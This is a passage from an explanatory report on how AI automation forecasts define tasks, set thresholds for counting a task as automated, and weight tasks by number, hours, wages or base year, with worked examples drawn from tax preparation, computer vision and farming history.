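Many forecasters shorten the list by counting only cognitive tasks, since AI may learn to do office work well before robots can do manual work. The boundary can depend on the occupation or on the individual task. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers only occupations that are mainly non-physical, which leaves out plumbers. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga have a category for purely digital tasks, which someone could do entirely on a computer. That would include a plumber's cost estimates but not fitting a pipe.

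Davidson defines cognitive tasks much more broadly. For a plumber, he includes processing the sights and sounds of the problem, choosing a plan and deciding "what specific actions to take second by second". He excludes only the bodily movement. Doing 100% of cognitive tasks in this sense is much harder than doing everything people do at a desk, because the AI would have to be able to guide robotic hands through a plumbing repair, even if nobody had built the hands.

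This makes the share hard to calculate. Davidson weights each task by what people earn while doing it, but a plumber thinks and moves in the same hour, and pay records don't split the wage between the two. Take an economy of one clerk and one plumber, who each earn $1,000 a week. The clerk earns it all for computer work. The plumber earns $200 for planning and paperwork on a computer and $800 for work on site. Suppose AI can do all the computer work but can't guide the work on site. If only computer work counts as cognitive, the cognitive work is worth $1,200 and AI can do 100% of it. If half the pay for site work is for the brain's part in it, the total rises to $1,600 and AI's share falls to 75%. If all of that pay is for the brain's part, the total is $2,000 and the share is 60%.

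Davidson acknowledges part of this difficulty in a footnote to his $10 trillion estimate for automating 20% of cognitive tasks. He calls the figure "a bit high" because many tasks have a physical component, though he thinks they all have some cognitive component.

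## When a single task counts as automated

Once a task is on the list, a forecaster still has to decide what AI must do before the task counts as automated. The loosest tests require only that AI save a worker some time, while the strictest require that nobody does the task for a living any more. The table applies seven tests to one task, preparing a client's tax return.

| Test | The tax return passes if |
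|---|---|
| Speed-up | A preparer who uses AI takes half as long or less |
| Demonstration | AI has prepared one correct return by itself |
| Professional standard | AI makes no more mistakes than a competent preparer, across the usual range of clients |
| Cost | AI costs less than the preparer's pay |
| Ready adoption | Firms could profitably switch to AI within a year |
| Enough copies | There is enough computing power for AI to do all the returns that people now prepare |
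| Replacement | People have stopped preparing returns |

The tests run roughly from weakest to strongest, but AI can pass a strong one and fail a weaker one. A firm might replace its preparers with AI that makes more mistakes than they did, if clients accept that in exchange for a much lower fee. AI might also prepare a correct return in a demonstration but save no time, because a preparer who can't tell its good returns from its bad ones has to redo them all.

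Epoch AI notes that the task ratings used in research often don't distinguish between AI doing a whole task, AI making workers more productive, and AI reducing the skill that a task requires. The speed-up test can miss the reduction in skill. If AI lets a school-leaver prepare tax returns that used to require an accountant, the firm pays lower wages, but the work may take just as many hours.

### Halving the time

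The best-known speed-up test comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They rated O*NET tasks by whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a worker of average expertise needs, with no loss of quality. Raters had to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words at once and knew nothing about the past year. They chose between four labels:

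- E0, no exposure: the model doesn't halve the time, or it lowers the quality.
- E1, direct exposure: the model alone, through a chat window, at least halves the time.
- E2, exposure through added software: the model alone isn't enough, but software built on top of it could halve the time.
- E3, exposure with images: the model would save significant time if combined with a system that can read and create images. The analysis merges this label with E2.

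The main estimate was that an LLM alone could at least halve the time needed for about 15% of tasks. With added software, the share rose to 47% in the human ratings and 56% in GPT-4's. The higher figures include any software that was "easy to imagine", even if nobody had built it. These are 2023 guesses about 2023 models, so they are now mainly of historical interest, but later studies still use the ratings.

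Equal quality means that the recipient wouldn't notice or care that the worker had used an LLM. This is a reasonable standard for a marketing email but a weak one for a tax return, since the client may not notice a mistake until the tax authority does. The raters knew LLMs well but came from a narrow range of occupations, so they judged many tasks they had never done. Their labels matched GPT-4's only about two-thirds of the time.

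Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it partly because raters could easily understand it, and partly because they expected the actual time savings to be smaller than the ratings implied. In a sample they checked themselves, AI could do the core of the work or nearly all of it for most of the tasks that passed.

A task can pass the test while people still do much of the work. If a tax preparer used to spend four hours on a return and now spends two, the task passes, but each return still takes two hours of human labour. If exposed tasks took up 15% of all working hours and AI exactly halved the time each one takes, it would save 7.5% of all working hours.

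A stricter reading of the same ratings gives a much lower estimate. The 2024 version of *GPTs are GPTs*, published in *Science*, estimates that just over 46% of jobs could have more than half their tasks affected by LLMs and the software built around them. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same task categories and finds that AI could do only about 1% of jobs entirely, without significant oversight. The second figure is lower partly because it requires every task in a job to qualify, rather than more than half, and partly because it requires AI to work without much supervision.

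### From one success to a professional standard

A single successful demonstration is weak evidence because unreliable systems succeed sometimes. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) tested AI models on 51 fairly simple US federal tax returns and provided all the information needed to calculate them. The best model got fewer than a third right. Those models are well out of date, but any system that gets 30% of returns right has an 83% chance of getting at least one right in five independent attempts.

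Calculation is also only the last step in filing. *TaxBench* (2026), a test still in development at Columbia University's DAPLab, covers more of the job. An AI agent receives some of the facts, official guidance and a blank return. It has to get the remaining facts from a simulated taxpayer, who answers only the specific question asked.

Columbia DAPLab scores the results in three ways: whether the final outcome is right, what share of the key entries are right, and whether all of them are right. The choice of measure can change the score a lot. Suppose a return has 30 key entries and AI gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It would score 99% on entries but get every key entry right on only about 74% of returns.

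"Professional standard" is vague too, because professionals make mistakes. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI that interprets images, set the standard at the minimum accuracy a worker needs to be fit for the job. A follow-up, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), used the typical error rate of people who now do the task. Suppose a typical tax preparer makes a mistake in 5% of returns, and firms fire anyone who makes mistakes in more than 10%. AI that makes mistakes in 7% of returns would meet the first standard but not the second.

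### Whether AI costs less than the worker

Cost tests compare the price of using AI with the pay of the people who do the task. The result can differ between firms that use the same AI. Suppose a tax preparer earns $40 an hour and spends four hours on each return, for a labour cost of $160. AI costs $10 a return to run, but connecting it to the firm's records and keeping it working costs $50,000 a year. At a firm with 1,000 returns a year, AI would cost $60 per return and save money. At a firm with 100 returns, it would cost $510 per return, so the firm would keep its preparer.

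Svanberg and colleagues applied this kind of test to computer vision, AI that interprets images. They searched O*NET by hand and found 414 tasks in US businesses outside farming that such systems might take over, such as checking products for defects. They then surveyed people familiar with the tasks about the accuracy required, and estimated the cost of building a system that accurate and running it for five years. A task was worth automating at a firm if the system cost less than employing people to do the task.

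Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a small bakery where five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, spend about 6% of their work checking ingredient quality. A camera and a vision system might do this, but would save only about $14,000 a year. The researchers estimate that the engineering would cost $1.765 million up front and about $243,000 a year for maintenance. At those prices, a bakery would need roughly 220 bakers to break even over five years, before paying for data or computing power.

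Across the economy, the vision tasks worth automating accounted for 23% of the pay for all vision tasks. They made up 0.4% of all pay in these businesses, while vision tasks as a whole made up 1.6%. According to Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, which summarises the study, 80% of vision tasks could technically be automated. Most of the drop from 1.6% to 0.4% therefore comes from cost rather than the AI's technical limits.

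The 23% estimate is fairly robust to changes in any single assumption. Varying one cost at a time never raised it above 33%, and assuming AI did work worth twice as much as a person's raised it to 30%. Even with free data, free computing power and only a small engineering team, the share reached only 49%, because many vision tasks take up a small part of a few people's time at a small firm.

How much work is worth automating depends most on whether firms can share a system. According to Brookings, if suppliers served whole industries at competitive prices, up to 88% of the pay for vision tasks would be for work worth automating. The 23% figure is a poor guide to how much work is worth automating in 2026 because it is based on each firm building its own system. That arrangement fits the vision systems of 2023 better than the general-purpose models that many firms now rent from the same few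 suppliers, although Brookings argues that even ready-made models need costly adaptation to each use.

In *AI and Scale*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) add falling computing prices to a similar model. They project that computer vision automation will reach 23% of firms by 2035, and that these firms will account for 60% of employment. The match with the earlier 23% is a coincidence. The 60% covers all jobs at these firms, so it is not the share of work that AI would do.

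### When it is cheapest to automate part of a task

Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a firm either automates a vision task or leaves it to people. In Li and colleagues' model, firms choose how accurate to make their AI, and people do whatever work it leaves unfinished. Greater accuracy saves more labour, but each further gain costs more than the one before. Firms often stop paying for improvements before AI can do the task alone, because the next one would cost more than the labour it saves.

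To estimate the labour saved, Li and colleagues treat a task as a process of reducing uncertainty, such as narrowing down what an X-ray shows. The share of human work that AI saves is

$$r = \frac{H_{\text{task}} - H_{\text{AI}}}{H_{\text{task}} - H_{\text{req}}}$$

where $H_{\text{task}}$ is the uncertainty at the start, $H_{\text{AI}}$ is what remains after AI has done its part, and $H_{\text{req}}$ is what remains when the work meets the required standard. If the task starts with 6 units of uncertainty, AI reduces it to 1.5 and the standard is 1, AI has done 4.5 of the 5 units of work, or 90%.

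The last labour savings are expensive to achieve. For a simple task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a part is defective, a small system saves about 80% of the labour. A system 20 times the size, trained on four times as much data for five times as many steps, saves about 91%. Whether the extra 11 points are worth the money depends on how much people earn for doing the task.

In the model, AI takes over work worth 10.8% of the pay for vision work if each firm builds its own system. Full automation accounts for 2.4 points of this and partial automation for the other 8.4. A task counts as fully automated when AI does the whole visual part, even if a person still has to listen to an engine or lift a bag. If one system could serve everyone in the economy who does the same task, the total would rise to 99.6%, with 95.8 points from full automation.

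Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the lasting outcome, not a stage on the way to full automation. Their numbers support this only where firms can't share systems widely. Their model may also make partial automation look easier than it is. It assumes that people's working time falls in proportion to the uncertainty AI removes, and the evidence for this comes largely from psychology experiments on reaction and reading times. The model also includes no separate cost for finding AI's mistakes.

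Partial automation also makes an automation share harder to calculate, because the formula scores each task as either 1 or 0. Suppose an economy has ten equally paid tasks and AI does 90% of the work in each. The automation share is 0% if a task counts only when AI does all of it, 90% if each task counts in proportion to the labour saved, and 100% if a task counts once AI halves the time it takes. In Li and colleagues' model, AI did a similar share of the visual work in partly automated tasks, 93.4% on average, when each system served a whole group of similar firms. Counting in proportion best shows how much labour AI saves, but it hides the fact that every task in this example still needs a person.

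### "Readily", "perform" and "automate"

Davidson's definitions combine several of these tests. He uses "readily" to mean that firms could adapt to the AI profitably and within a year. A task doesn't count if AI could do it only after people had done a lot of work to reorganise workflows and prepare its inputs. For example, a tax firm with 20 years of client records on paper might need two years to digitise them. If most firms were like this, AI could not readily prepare tax returns, however good it was at tax.

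The year is how long firms would need if they tried, which they may not. Davidson acknowledges that his model ignores delays between developing AI and putting it to use, and he expects AI's real effects generally to come more slowly than its abilities.

Davidson doesn't separately test what AI costs to run, because he expects it to be cheaper than a person as soon as it can do the task. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that enough computing power to run a human brain would cost about $10 an hour. At the time, a chip that rented for $1 an hour could do about 10¹⁴ calculations a second, and a common estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵. Davidson allows that AI could still cost more than a person if demand for it pushes up the price of chips, or if the first AI able to do a task is very expensive to run. In Svanberg and colleagues' bakery, the obstacle is the cost of building a vision system,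 not the cost of running it. The bakery's task would still fail Davidson's test, because adapting the AI to it wouldn't be profitable.

Davidson also distinguishes between AI that can "perform" a task and AI that can "automate" it. Suppose AI can perform half of all cognitive tasks, but there is only enough computing power to run one copy. It can't automate them, because one copy can't replace all the people who do those tasks. To automate a task, AI has to produce more than people currently do. If people write a billion emails a day, for example, AI must be able to write more than a billion that are just as useful.

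Suppose people prepare 100 million tax returns a year and there is only enough computing power for AI to prepare 30 million. AI can then perform the task but not automate it. The number of people AI has to replace to automate tax preparation can also grow, for example if AI takes over bookkeeping first and the bookkeepers start preparing tax returns.

Davidson defines AGI as AI that can readily perform roughly all cognitive tasks, but his takeoff forecast ends when AI could readily automate them all. By these definitions, AGI could arrive some time before there is enough computing power to replace everyone.

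Even "automate" in this sense describes what AI could do. AI could readily automate tax preparation while every preparer still had a job, although most people told that AI "could automate" their work within a year would probably expect to lose their jobs. Only the replacement test depends on whether replacement has actually happened. Epoch AI calls successful automation the strongest signal that AI can do a task, but automation can come long after AI is able to do the task, and people may keep doing it themselves for reasons that have little to do with AI's abilities.

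### When a person has to stay involved

The most common reason to keep a person is to check the result, and the time this takes can decide whether a task counts as automated, even with the same AI and error rate. If AI prepares a return and an accountant can check it in half an hour, the work easily passes the speed-up test. In the example of the firm with 1,000 returns, it also passes the cost test, because the AI costs $60 and the accountant $20, for a total of $80 compared with $160 without AI. If the accountant has to go through every receipt again and needs three hours, the total rises to $180 and the work fails both tests.

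One solution is to list checking as a separate task, so that preparing the return counts as automated and checking it does not. This shows what people still do. But a firm may keep the check out of habit or caution after checkers stop finding mistakes. Eloundou and colleagues also found the need for oversight hard to predict, even where AI performs as well as people or better.

Some tasks legally require a person. Eloundou and colleagues' raters often had difficulty with tasks where a rule or social norm called for human judgement or empathy, and their instructions are inconsistent on these cases. Under the instructions, prescribing medication counts as exposed (E2) even though a person must make the final decision, while any task that needs a high degree of human interaction, such as an in-person demonstration, counts as not exposed (E0).

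Davidson treats regulation as a possible barrier to using capable AI, so a task can apparently count as automated even if the law keeps AI from doing it. Suppose a country required an accountant to prepare every tax return. AI could pass every test in the table except replacement, and repealing the law could then change who does the work without any change in the AI. Ignoring the law makes sense when forecasting what AI will be able to do, but it would be a serious mistake when forecasting how many accountants will have jobs.

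It is harder to decide whether a task counts as automated when customers want a person, because the person may be part of what they are paying for. Someone facing a tax audit may want an accountant to sit down with them and explain what will happen. AI can pass without that meeting if the task is to produce a correct return, but it fails if the task is to reassure the client and only a person can do that.

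## Weighting tasks by number, hours or wages

After deciding which tasks count as automated, a forecaster still has to decide how much each one counts. The usual options are to count every task equally, to weight it by the hours people spend on it, or to weight it by what they earn in those hours. Suppose there are $n$ tasks, people spend $h_i$ hours on task $i$ and earn $p_i$ an hour for it, and $a_i$ is 1 if AI passes the test for the task and 0 if not. The three shares are

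$$\text{by number} = \frac{\sum_i a_i}{n} \qquad \text{by hours} = \frac{\sum_i h_i a_i}{\sum_i h_i} \qquad \text{by wages} = \frac{\sum_i p_i h_i a_i}{\sum_i p_i h_i}$$

The table applies the three weightings to a small economy with three kinds of work. The last three columns give the automation share if AI can do only the kind of work in that row.

| Work | Tasks | Hours a week | Pay per hour | Total pay | By number | By hours | By wages |
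|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical work | 4 | 20 | $20 | $400 | 40% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Care | 4 | 60 | $20 | $1,200 | 40% | 60% | 37.5% |
| Legal analysis | 2 | 20 | $80 | $1,600 | 20% | 20% | 50% |

An AI system that can do only the clerical work has automated 40% of the work by number of tasks but 12.5% by wages, while one that can do only the legal analysis has automated 20% by number of tasks but 50% by wages. Both have automated the same share by hours.

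The share by wages is higher than the share by hours whenever the automated work pays better than average. The average wage here is $32 an hour, and legal analysis pays two and a half times that, so it makes up 20% of hours but 50% of wages. The share by hours is lower than the share by number when the automated tasks are shorter than average. A clerical task takes five hours a week and the average task takes ten, so clerical tasks make up 40% of tasks but 20% of hours.

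The choice of weighting can move a forecast by many years. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to master legal analysis in 2028, clerical work in 2030 and care work in 2040. AI then reaches the 50% milestone in 2028 if tasks are weighted by wages, in 2030 if they are weighted by number and in 2040 if they are weighted by hours, although the forecaster's expectations about AI are the same in all three cases.

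### Why researchers rarely weight by hours

Counting tasks is easy, but weighting them by hours is hard because the O*NET survey asks workers how often they do each task and not how long it takes. Researchers have therefore used various substitutes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list the weights in ten earlier studies, grouped here by type:

| Weight for each task | Studies | Meant to measure time? |
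|---|---|---|
| Importance rating | 2 | No |
| Importance rating multiplied by a measure of the researchers' own | 1 | No |
| Average of importance, frequency and relevance | 1 | No |
| 1 for core tasks, 0.5 for supplemental tasks | 1 | No |
| Frequency, converted into time | 2 | Yes |
| Frequency multiplied by times that the researchers assigned | 1 | Yes |
| Frequency multiplied by importance | 1 | Yes |
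| A language model's estimate of the time | 1 | Yes |

A task's importance is a poor proxy for the time workers spend on it. Barbers rate both cutting hair and sterilising their instruments as highly important, but they surely spend far more of the day cutting hair. Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the distinction between core and supplemental tasks explains only 1.3% of the variation in how long people spend on different tasks.

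Weighting tasks by frequency has the opposite weakness, since it gives a phone call as much weight as a data analysis done equally often. *Who Counts as Exposed?* uses frequency weights that combine how often workers do a task with how many of them do it, and says they approximate working time.

### Estimating how long each task takes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use O*NET's data on how often workers do a task and estimate how long it takes each time, which O*NET doesn't report. If a worker does task $t$ an average of $f_t$ times a day and it takes $d_t$ hours each time, the worker spends $f_t \times d_t$ hours a day on it.

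$f_t$ is the average of the survey answers across all respondents, after each answer is converted into times per day. "Hourly or more" counts as seven times a day and "several times daily" as two, while rarer tasks get fractions based on how many hours and weeks people in the occupation work.

They first asked a language model for $d_t$ directly, but the answers often added up to more hours than people work. They then asked GPT-5.2 an easier question about every pair of tasks in an occupation: which of the two takes longer on a single occasion? They discarded low-confidence answers and combined the rest into a ranking from longest to shortest.

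A ranking doesn't give hours, so they used a linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under a set of constraints. The times must add up to a seven-hour day, which leaves an hour for breaks and work that O*NET doesn't list. Each task must take at least a fixed amount of time longer than the next one in the ranking. Many sets of times can satisfy both rules, so the program picks the one with the largest gap between the longest and shortest tasks.

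Suppose an office worker makes four calls, attends two meetings and writes one report in a seven-hour day. Each meeting takes at least an hour longer than a call, and the report takes at least an hour longer than a meeting. The gap between the report and a call is largest when each call takes no time, each meeting takes one hour and the report takes five, which is obviously wrong about the calls. Another solution makes the smallest daily total as large as possible, and gives 1.7 hours in total to calls, 2.9 to meetings and 2.4 to the report.

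The choice between these two solutions matters much less for real occupations, because the margins between 20 or so tasks use up most of the day. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried both, the share of working time exposed to AI hardly changed. But in 64% of occupations, the margins added up to more than the whole day, so the program had no solution until the researchers stopped enforcing the ranking for at least one of the shortest tasks.

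They tested the estimates in several ways, first by searching for other sets of times that satisfied the same constraints. In an average occupation, the most different set they found differed from the published one by 1.5 hours, on a measure that combines the differences for all tasks. They call the range of solutions small in one place and "non-negligible" in another. The second description seems fairer for a seven-hour day.

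They also asked 52 workers in five occupations to compare tasks from their own jobs. The published order matched the workers' combined ranking about as well as a typical worker's own ranking did, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.66, where 1 means an identical order. This is the best evidence for the method, but it tests only the order of the tasks. Workers could agree that a report takes longer than a call but disagree on whether it takes twice as long or 20 times as long. All five occupations, including law and software development, are also mostly desk work, so the comparison gives little reason to trust the times for plumbers or nurses.

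The estimates also correlate at 0.55 with an earlier set that researchers at Anthropic got by asking a language model for each task's share of the working day. This is weaker support than it looks, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried several cut-offs for discarding uncertain comparisons and chose the final one partly for giving the highest correlation with the Anthropic estimates.

The task frequencies come from O*NET, and only a few were checked for plausibility. Dental hygienists, for example, clean deposits from teeth about six times a day and run a community health clinic about once every thousand days.

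### What changes when tasks are weighted by time

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared their time weights with the core and supplemental weights, counting a task as exposed if AI at least halves the time it takes. Weighting by time lowers the exposed share for massage therapists from 44% to 16%. AI could help them write treatment plans, keep records and refer clients to other therapists, but they spend most of the day giving massages. For forest and conservation workers, the share falls from 29% to about 4%, because they spend much less time counting trees than cutting them down.

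Weighting tasks by time instead of counting them raises the exposed share for actuaries from 37% to 89%. Many of their tasks involve dealing with people, such as negotiating terms or testifying before public agencies, but they spend most of their time on calculation and analysis. Time weights lower the exposed share in most occupations but raise it in the most exposed ones, so counting tasks understates the differences between occupations.

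Weighting tasks by time also changes which occupations rank as most exposed. Eleven of the top 25 drop out, nine of them clerical or customer service occupations such as telemarketers and loan clerks. Their replacements include economists, statisticians, actuaries and judicial law clerks.

Some of the 11 occupations that drop out of the top 25 are still highly exposed, so the reshuffle is less dramatic than it sounds. Telemarketers drop out with 86% of their time exposed, about one percentage point below the occupation in 25th place. Four of the 11 have a higher share exposed by time than by task and drop out only because others rise further. Bookkeeping clerks, for instance, go from 76% by task to 80% by time. The finding is good evidence that counting tasks understates the exposure of analytical jobs, but not that clerical jobs are safe.

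### Dividing a salary among tasks

Time shares within an occupation are also the usual starting point for wage weights. Official statistics report how many people work in an occupation and what they earn, but employers pay people for jobs, not for separate tasks. Someone has to divide the pay among the tasks by assumption. The most common assumption is that pay is proportional to time:

$$\text{pay for task } t = \text{workers} \times \text{average pay} \times \text{share of time spent on } t$$

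Suppose a surgeon earns $12,000 for a 40-hour week, or $300 an hour, and spends 30 hours treating patients and ten filling in forms. If pay is divided in proportion to time, the forms account for $3,000, or 25% of the surgeon's pay. But the hospital might be able to hire a clerk to fill in the same forms for $30 an hour, which would cost $300, or 2.5% of the surgeon's pay. If a researcher instead divided pay in proportion to importance, and surgeons rated treating patients 5 out of 5 and the forms 3, the forms would account for $4,500, or 37.5%.

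The best assumption depends on what the surgeon would do without the forms. If patients are waiting and an operating theatre is available, the surgeon can treat patients for ten more hours, and the hospital gains time for which it normally pays $3,000. Dividing pay by time then gives about the right value. If no more patients need treatment, AI that fills in the forms is worth much less, and may save the hospital nothing if the surgeon's salary stays the same.

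The clerk's wage is a better guide to the value of the forms as a separate piece of work, but it can be too low. If a clerk could do them, the hospital could already have paid $300 to free ten hours of the surgeon's time. It hasn't, perhaps because the forms require medical knowledge or because the hospital is badly organised.

Dividing a worker's pay among tasks by the time each takes generally makes the routine parts of well-paid jobs look as valuable as the hardest parts. If AI learns to do the paperwork of surgeons, lawyers and executives before the rest of their work, a wage-weighted share will probably rise too quickly at first. For example, AI could appear to have automated a quarter of a surgeon's work by value when it had automated only paperwork that a clerk might have done.

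### The Iceberg Index and the UK civil service

Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) produced the best-known wage-weighted estimate for the United States in *The Iceberg Index*, a study led by MIT researchers. They estimate that AI can perform skills worth 11.7% of US wages. They value these skills at about $1.2 trillion a year, though 11.7% of their $9.4 trillion total for the labour market is closer to $1.1 trillion. Computing and technology occupations, where people use AI most visibly, account for only 2.2% of wages.

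To get these figures, Chopra and colleagues listed more than 13,000 AI tools, such as coding assistants and programs for automating office work. A language model inferred which skills each tool could perform, and people reviewed the results. The researchers weighted each occupation's skills by importance, then combined the results across occupations using employment and wages. They therefore divided pay among skills by importance rather than by time. In the surgeon example, dividing pay by time gave the forms their highest value.

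The paper states that the index "does not predict job losses, adoption timelines, or net employment effects", and compares it to a map of earthquake zones, which shows the places at risk but not when an earthquake will happen. A financial analyst, for example, might hand over much of the document processing to AI and still have a job. The 11.7% figure excludes robots and reflects the tools available in 2025.

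The 11.7% figure may have been too high or too low even for 2025. Chopra and colleagues count a skill as automatable if AI has demonstrated it in at least one setting and assume it carries over to other occupations, which makes the figure an upper bound. But they count only tools that firms can already use, not everything the best models could do, so they call the estimate conservative.

The wage data may also distort the weights because they use median pay, which leaves out much of what the highest earners make. If three lawyers earn $60,000, $90,000 and $300,000, their total pay is $450,000, but three times the median is only $270,000. An estimate based on medians gives too little weight to occupations with a few very high earners.

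As a check, Chopra and colleagues sorted US states into three groups by exposure, and again by how much people there used Anthropic's Claude. The two groupings matched for 69% of states, about twice the rate expected by chance. The check used only figures for technology occupations, so it supports the geographic pattern of the 2.2% figure but is little evidence for the size of the 11.7% figure. Chopra and colleagues also state that AI can perform about 16% of classified labour tasks. This is higher than the share of wages, which could be because AI is better at low-paid work, but the two figures may also cover different kinds of work.

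Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 UK civil service job adverts instead of using a standard task list. They used eight AI models to estimate what fraction of each task current AI could do, so a task could count in part. They then averaged these fractions for each job and multiplied the average by the job's estimated salary and the number of staff it represented. They estimated that current AI could do work accounting for £7.54 billion of a £21.08 billion salary bill, or about 36%.

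Ledingham and colleagues had no data on how civil servants spend their time, so they assumed that job adverts list the most time-consuming tasks first. Each task gets three-quarters of the weight of the one before it. In an advert with eight tasks, the first counts for 28% of the job and the last for 4%. They based this ratio on conversations with hiring managers and haven't formally tested it, but other ratios, including equal weights, gave similar overall results. The adverts themselves may be a more serious problem. They are meant to attract applicants, and Ledingham and colleagues say they often leave out routine administration, which AI is more likely to be able to do.

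They also say that the government has not saved the £7.54 billion. How much it could save depends on what happens to the jobs. Salaries for roles in which AI could do an unusually large part of nearly every task total £1.23 billion, and AI could do £0.60 billion worth of that work. If managers don't refill those posts when people leave, the government could save the full £1.23 billion, but if staff spend the freed time on other work, the salary bill doesn't fall.

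Weighting by salary made almost no difference in this study. AI could do 36.3% of the work when the tasks were weighted by staff numbers alone. The salary-weighted figure is close to this because AI could do a similar share of the work in junior and senior grades, between 30% and 37% in each. Wage weights matter more where the share of work AI can do varies with pay. This seems to be the case in the United States, where *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers* (Monroe, 2025) reports greater exposure among better-paid workers for some uses of AI.

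### The argument for equal weights

Counting a valve adjustment and a heart operation equally seems hard to defend, but some economic models call for it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, wanted to know how much of past US economic growth came from automation. Some tasks in their model are more important than others, but the model already accounts for this in its measure of productivity:

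$$\psi_i = \alpha_i^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}\,\tilde{\psi}_i$$

Here $\tilde{\psi}_i$ is how much of task $i$ a worker or machine can do, $\alpha_i$ is the importance of the task, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti set $\sigma$ at 0.3, which makes the exponent about −0.43. Doubling a task's importance has the same effect on output as making everyone, human or machine, 26% less productive at it. Productivity in the model already reflects importance, so weighting the automation share by importance would count it twice. Jones and Tonetti therefore use an unweighted average over tasks.

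Jones and Tonetti measured that average by asking an AI research tool from OpenAI to list the tasks in each sector and label which ones machines did in each decade. By this measure, the automated share of tasks in US private business was about a third in 1950. In recent years, it was about half in retail and over 85% in computer manufacturing. They themselves call this measurement "heroic".

The argument for equal weights is sound within the model, but an equally weighted share depends on how finely someone divides the work into tasks. The model provides no way to tell which division is right.

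Equal weights do have an advantage for studying past automation. Once machines take over a task completely, people spend no hours on it and earn nothing from it. Threshing grain by hand has almost no weight in today's hours or wages, so a share based on them would miss one of the largest changes in farming. A researcher could use hours or wages from an earlier year, but would have to choose which year.

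Jones and Tonetti don't always use equal weights. To estimate how much output would grow if AI fully automated software, they use software's share of GDP, about 2%. This is consistent with their argument because that calculation has no separate measure of software's importance, so they use its share of costs instead.

### Which weight to use

Outside such models, a simple count is mainly useful for describing how many different things AI can do. Because it gives a rare task as much weight as a common one, it is a misleading measure of how much work AI could take over.

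Hours are the better weight for forecasting how much working time AI could free. In the small economy at the start of this section, AI that could do the care work would affect 60% of working hours but only 37.5% of pay. A government planning for retraining would need the 60% figure, since carers need new work as much as lawyers do. Weighting by hours also avoids most of the surgeon problem, because it doesn't require deciding what an hour of form-filling is worth.

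Weighting by wages is more useful for estimating how much employers might pay for AI, or how much of national income now goes to people whose work it could do. It is also the closest of the three to definitions such as OpenAI's, which refers to "economically valuable" work. But pay is an imperfect measure of value because it depends on bargaining power, licensing rules and how many people can do the job, as well as on how much the work benefits others. If a union won carers a raise, the wage-weighted share of tasks that a legal-analysis AI could do would fall, even though neither the work nor the AI had changed.

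The choice of weighting matters most for milestones that cover the whole world. Suppose an American office worker earns $30 an hour, nine farm workers in a poor country each earn $1 an hour, and all ten work the same hours. AI that could do only the office job could automate 10% of hours but 77% of wages. Davidson's milestones weight tasks by economic value, so AI could reach a high share of the world's cognitive work while most of the people doing that work still did tasks it could not do.

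## Choosing the year whose economy is the yardstick

A weighted automation share depends on which year's hours or wages it uses as weights, because both change over time. Over long periods this choice can matter more than any other. Most people once worked on farms, and machines now do most of that work. Measured against that earlier economy, machines automated most human work long ago, though nobody thinks AGI arrived then.

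*ParrotRobot's Shortform* (ParrotRobot, 2025), a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, raised this problem for OpenAI's definition of AGI. More than half of England's workers used to farm, but it would make no sense to say that farm machines outperform people at most economically valuable work.

Suppose 75% of workers farm and machines take over 90% of what they do. If tasks are weighted by how people worked before the machines, the automation share is 67.5% (0.75 × 0.9). If farming has since shrunk to 1% of the economy, the share under the new weights is less than 1%.

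### Whether machines really took over most work

For the United States, 75% is about right. Weiss (1992), in *U. S. Labor Force Estimates and Economic Growth, 1800-1860*, estimated that 74.4% of the labour force worked on farms in 1800, while an older estimate was 83.3%. Both figures count workers rather than hours or pay. Weiss's labour force includes enslaved people aged ten and over, who earned no wages, so weighting by pay would leave out much of the farm work done in 1800.

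The 90% figure is also plausible, at least for wheat. In *Agriculture*, a chapter of *Historical Statistics of the United States*, Olmstead reports that an acre of wheat took 50 to 60 hours of labour in 1820, when people sowed by hand, cut the crop with sickles and threshed it with flails. It took eight to ten hours with horse-drawn machinery in 1890, and three or four with tractors, combine harvesters and trucks in 1930, which is 92% to 95% less than in 1820. The comparison assumes 20 bushels an acre throughout, so higher yields don't explain the drop. Labour per acre of maize fell less, by nearly 80% between 1850 and 1930.

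At least 80% of the labour in growing wheat had disappeared by 1890, two years before the first successful petrol tractor, so this account overstates the tractor's role. The 90% figure also measures labour saved, not tasks that machines did alone. A combine harvester needed a driver, so harvesting would not have counted as automated under any test that allows no human help.

Olmstead also gives farming's share of the US workforce at various dates. The table shows what the automation share would be if machines took over 90% of farm work and nothing else, using each year as the base year.

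| Base year | Farm share of workforce | Automation share |
|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 72% | 65% |
| 1850 | 64% | 58% |
| 1900 | 38% | 34% |
| 1950 | 11% | 10% |
| 2000 | 2.4% | 2% |

These machines would pass a milestone of "most" work if the base year were 1850, but would fall well short if it were 1900.

England is a weaker example than ParrotRobot suggests, because most people there had left farming before the machines arrived. Campop (2024), a group of population historians at Cambridge, puts agriculture at 47% of the labour force of England and Wales in 1701. *When did Britain industrialise?* (Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen, 2013) estimates that agriculture's share in Britain was down to 37% by 1759, more than 70 years before Cyrus McCormick invented his reaper in the United States. Farm machines could therefore have automated only about a third of British work, unless the base year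 is set centuries earlier, when farming's share was larger but much of its later decline had other causes.

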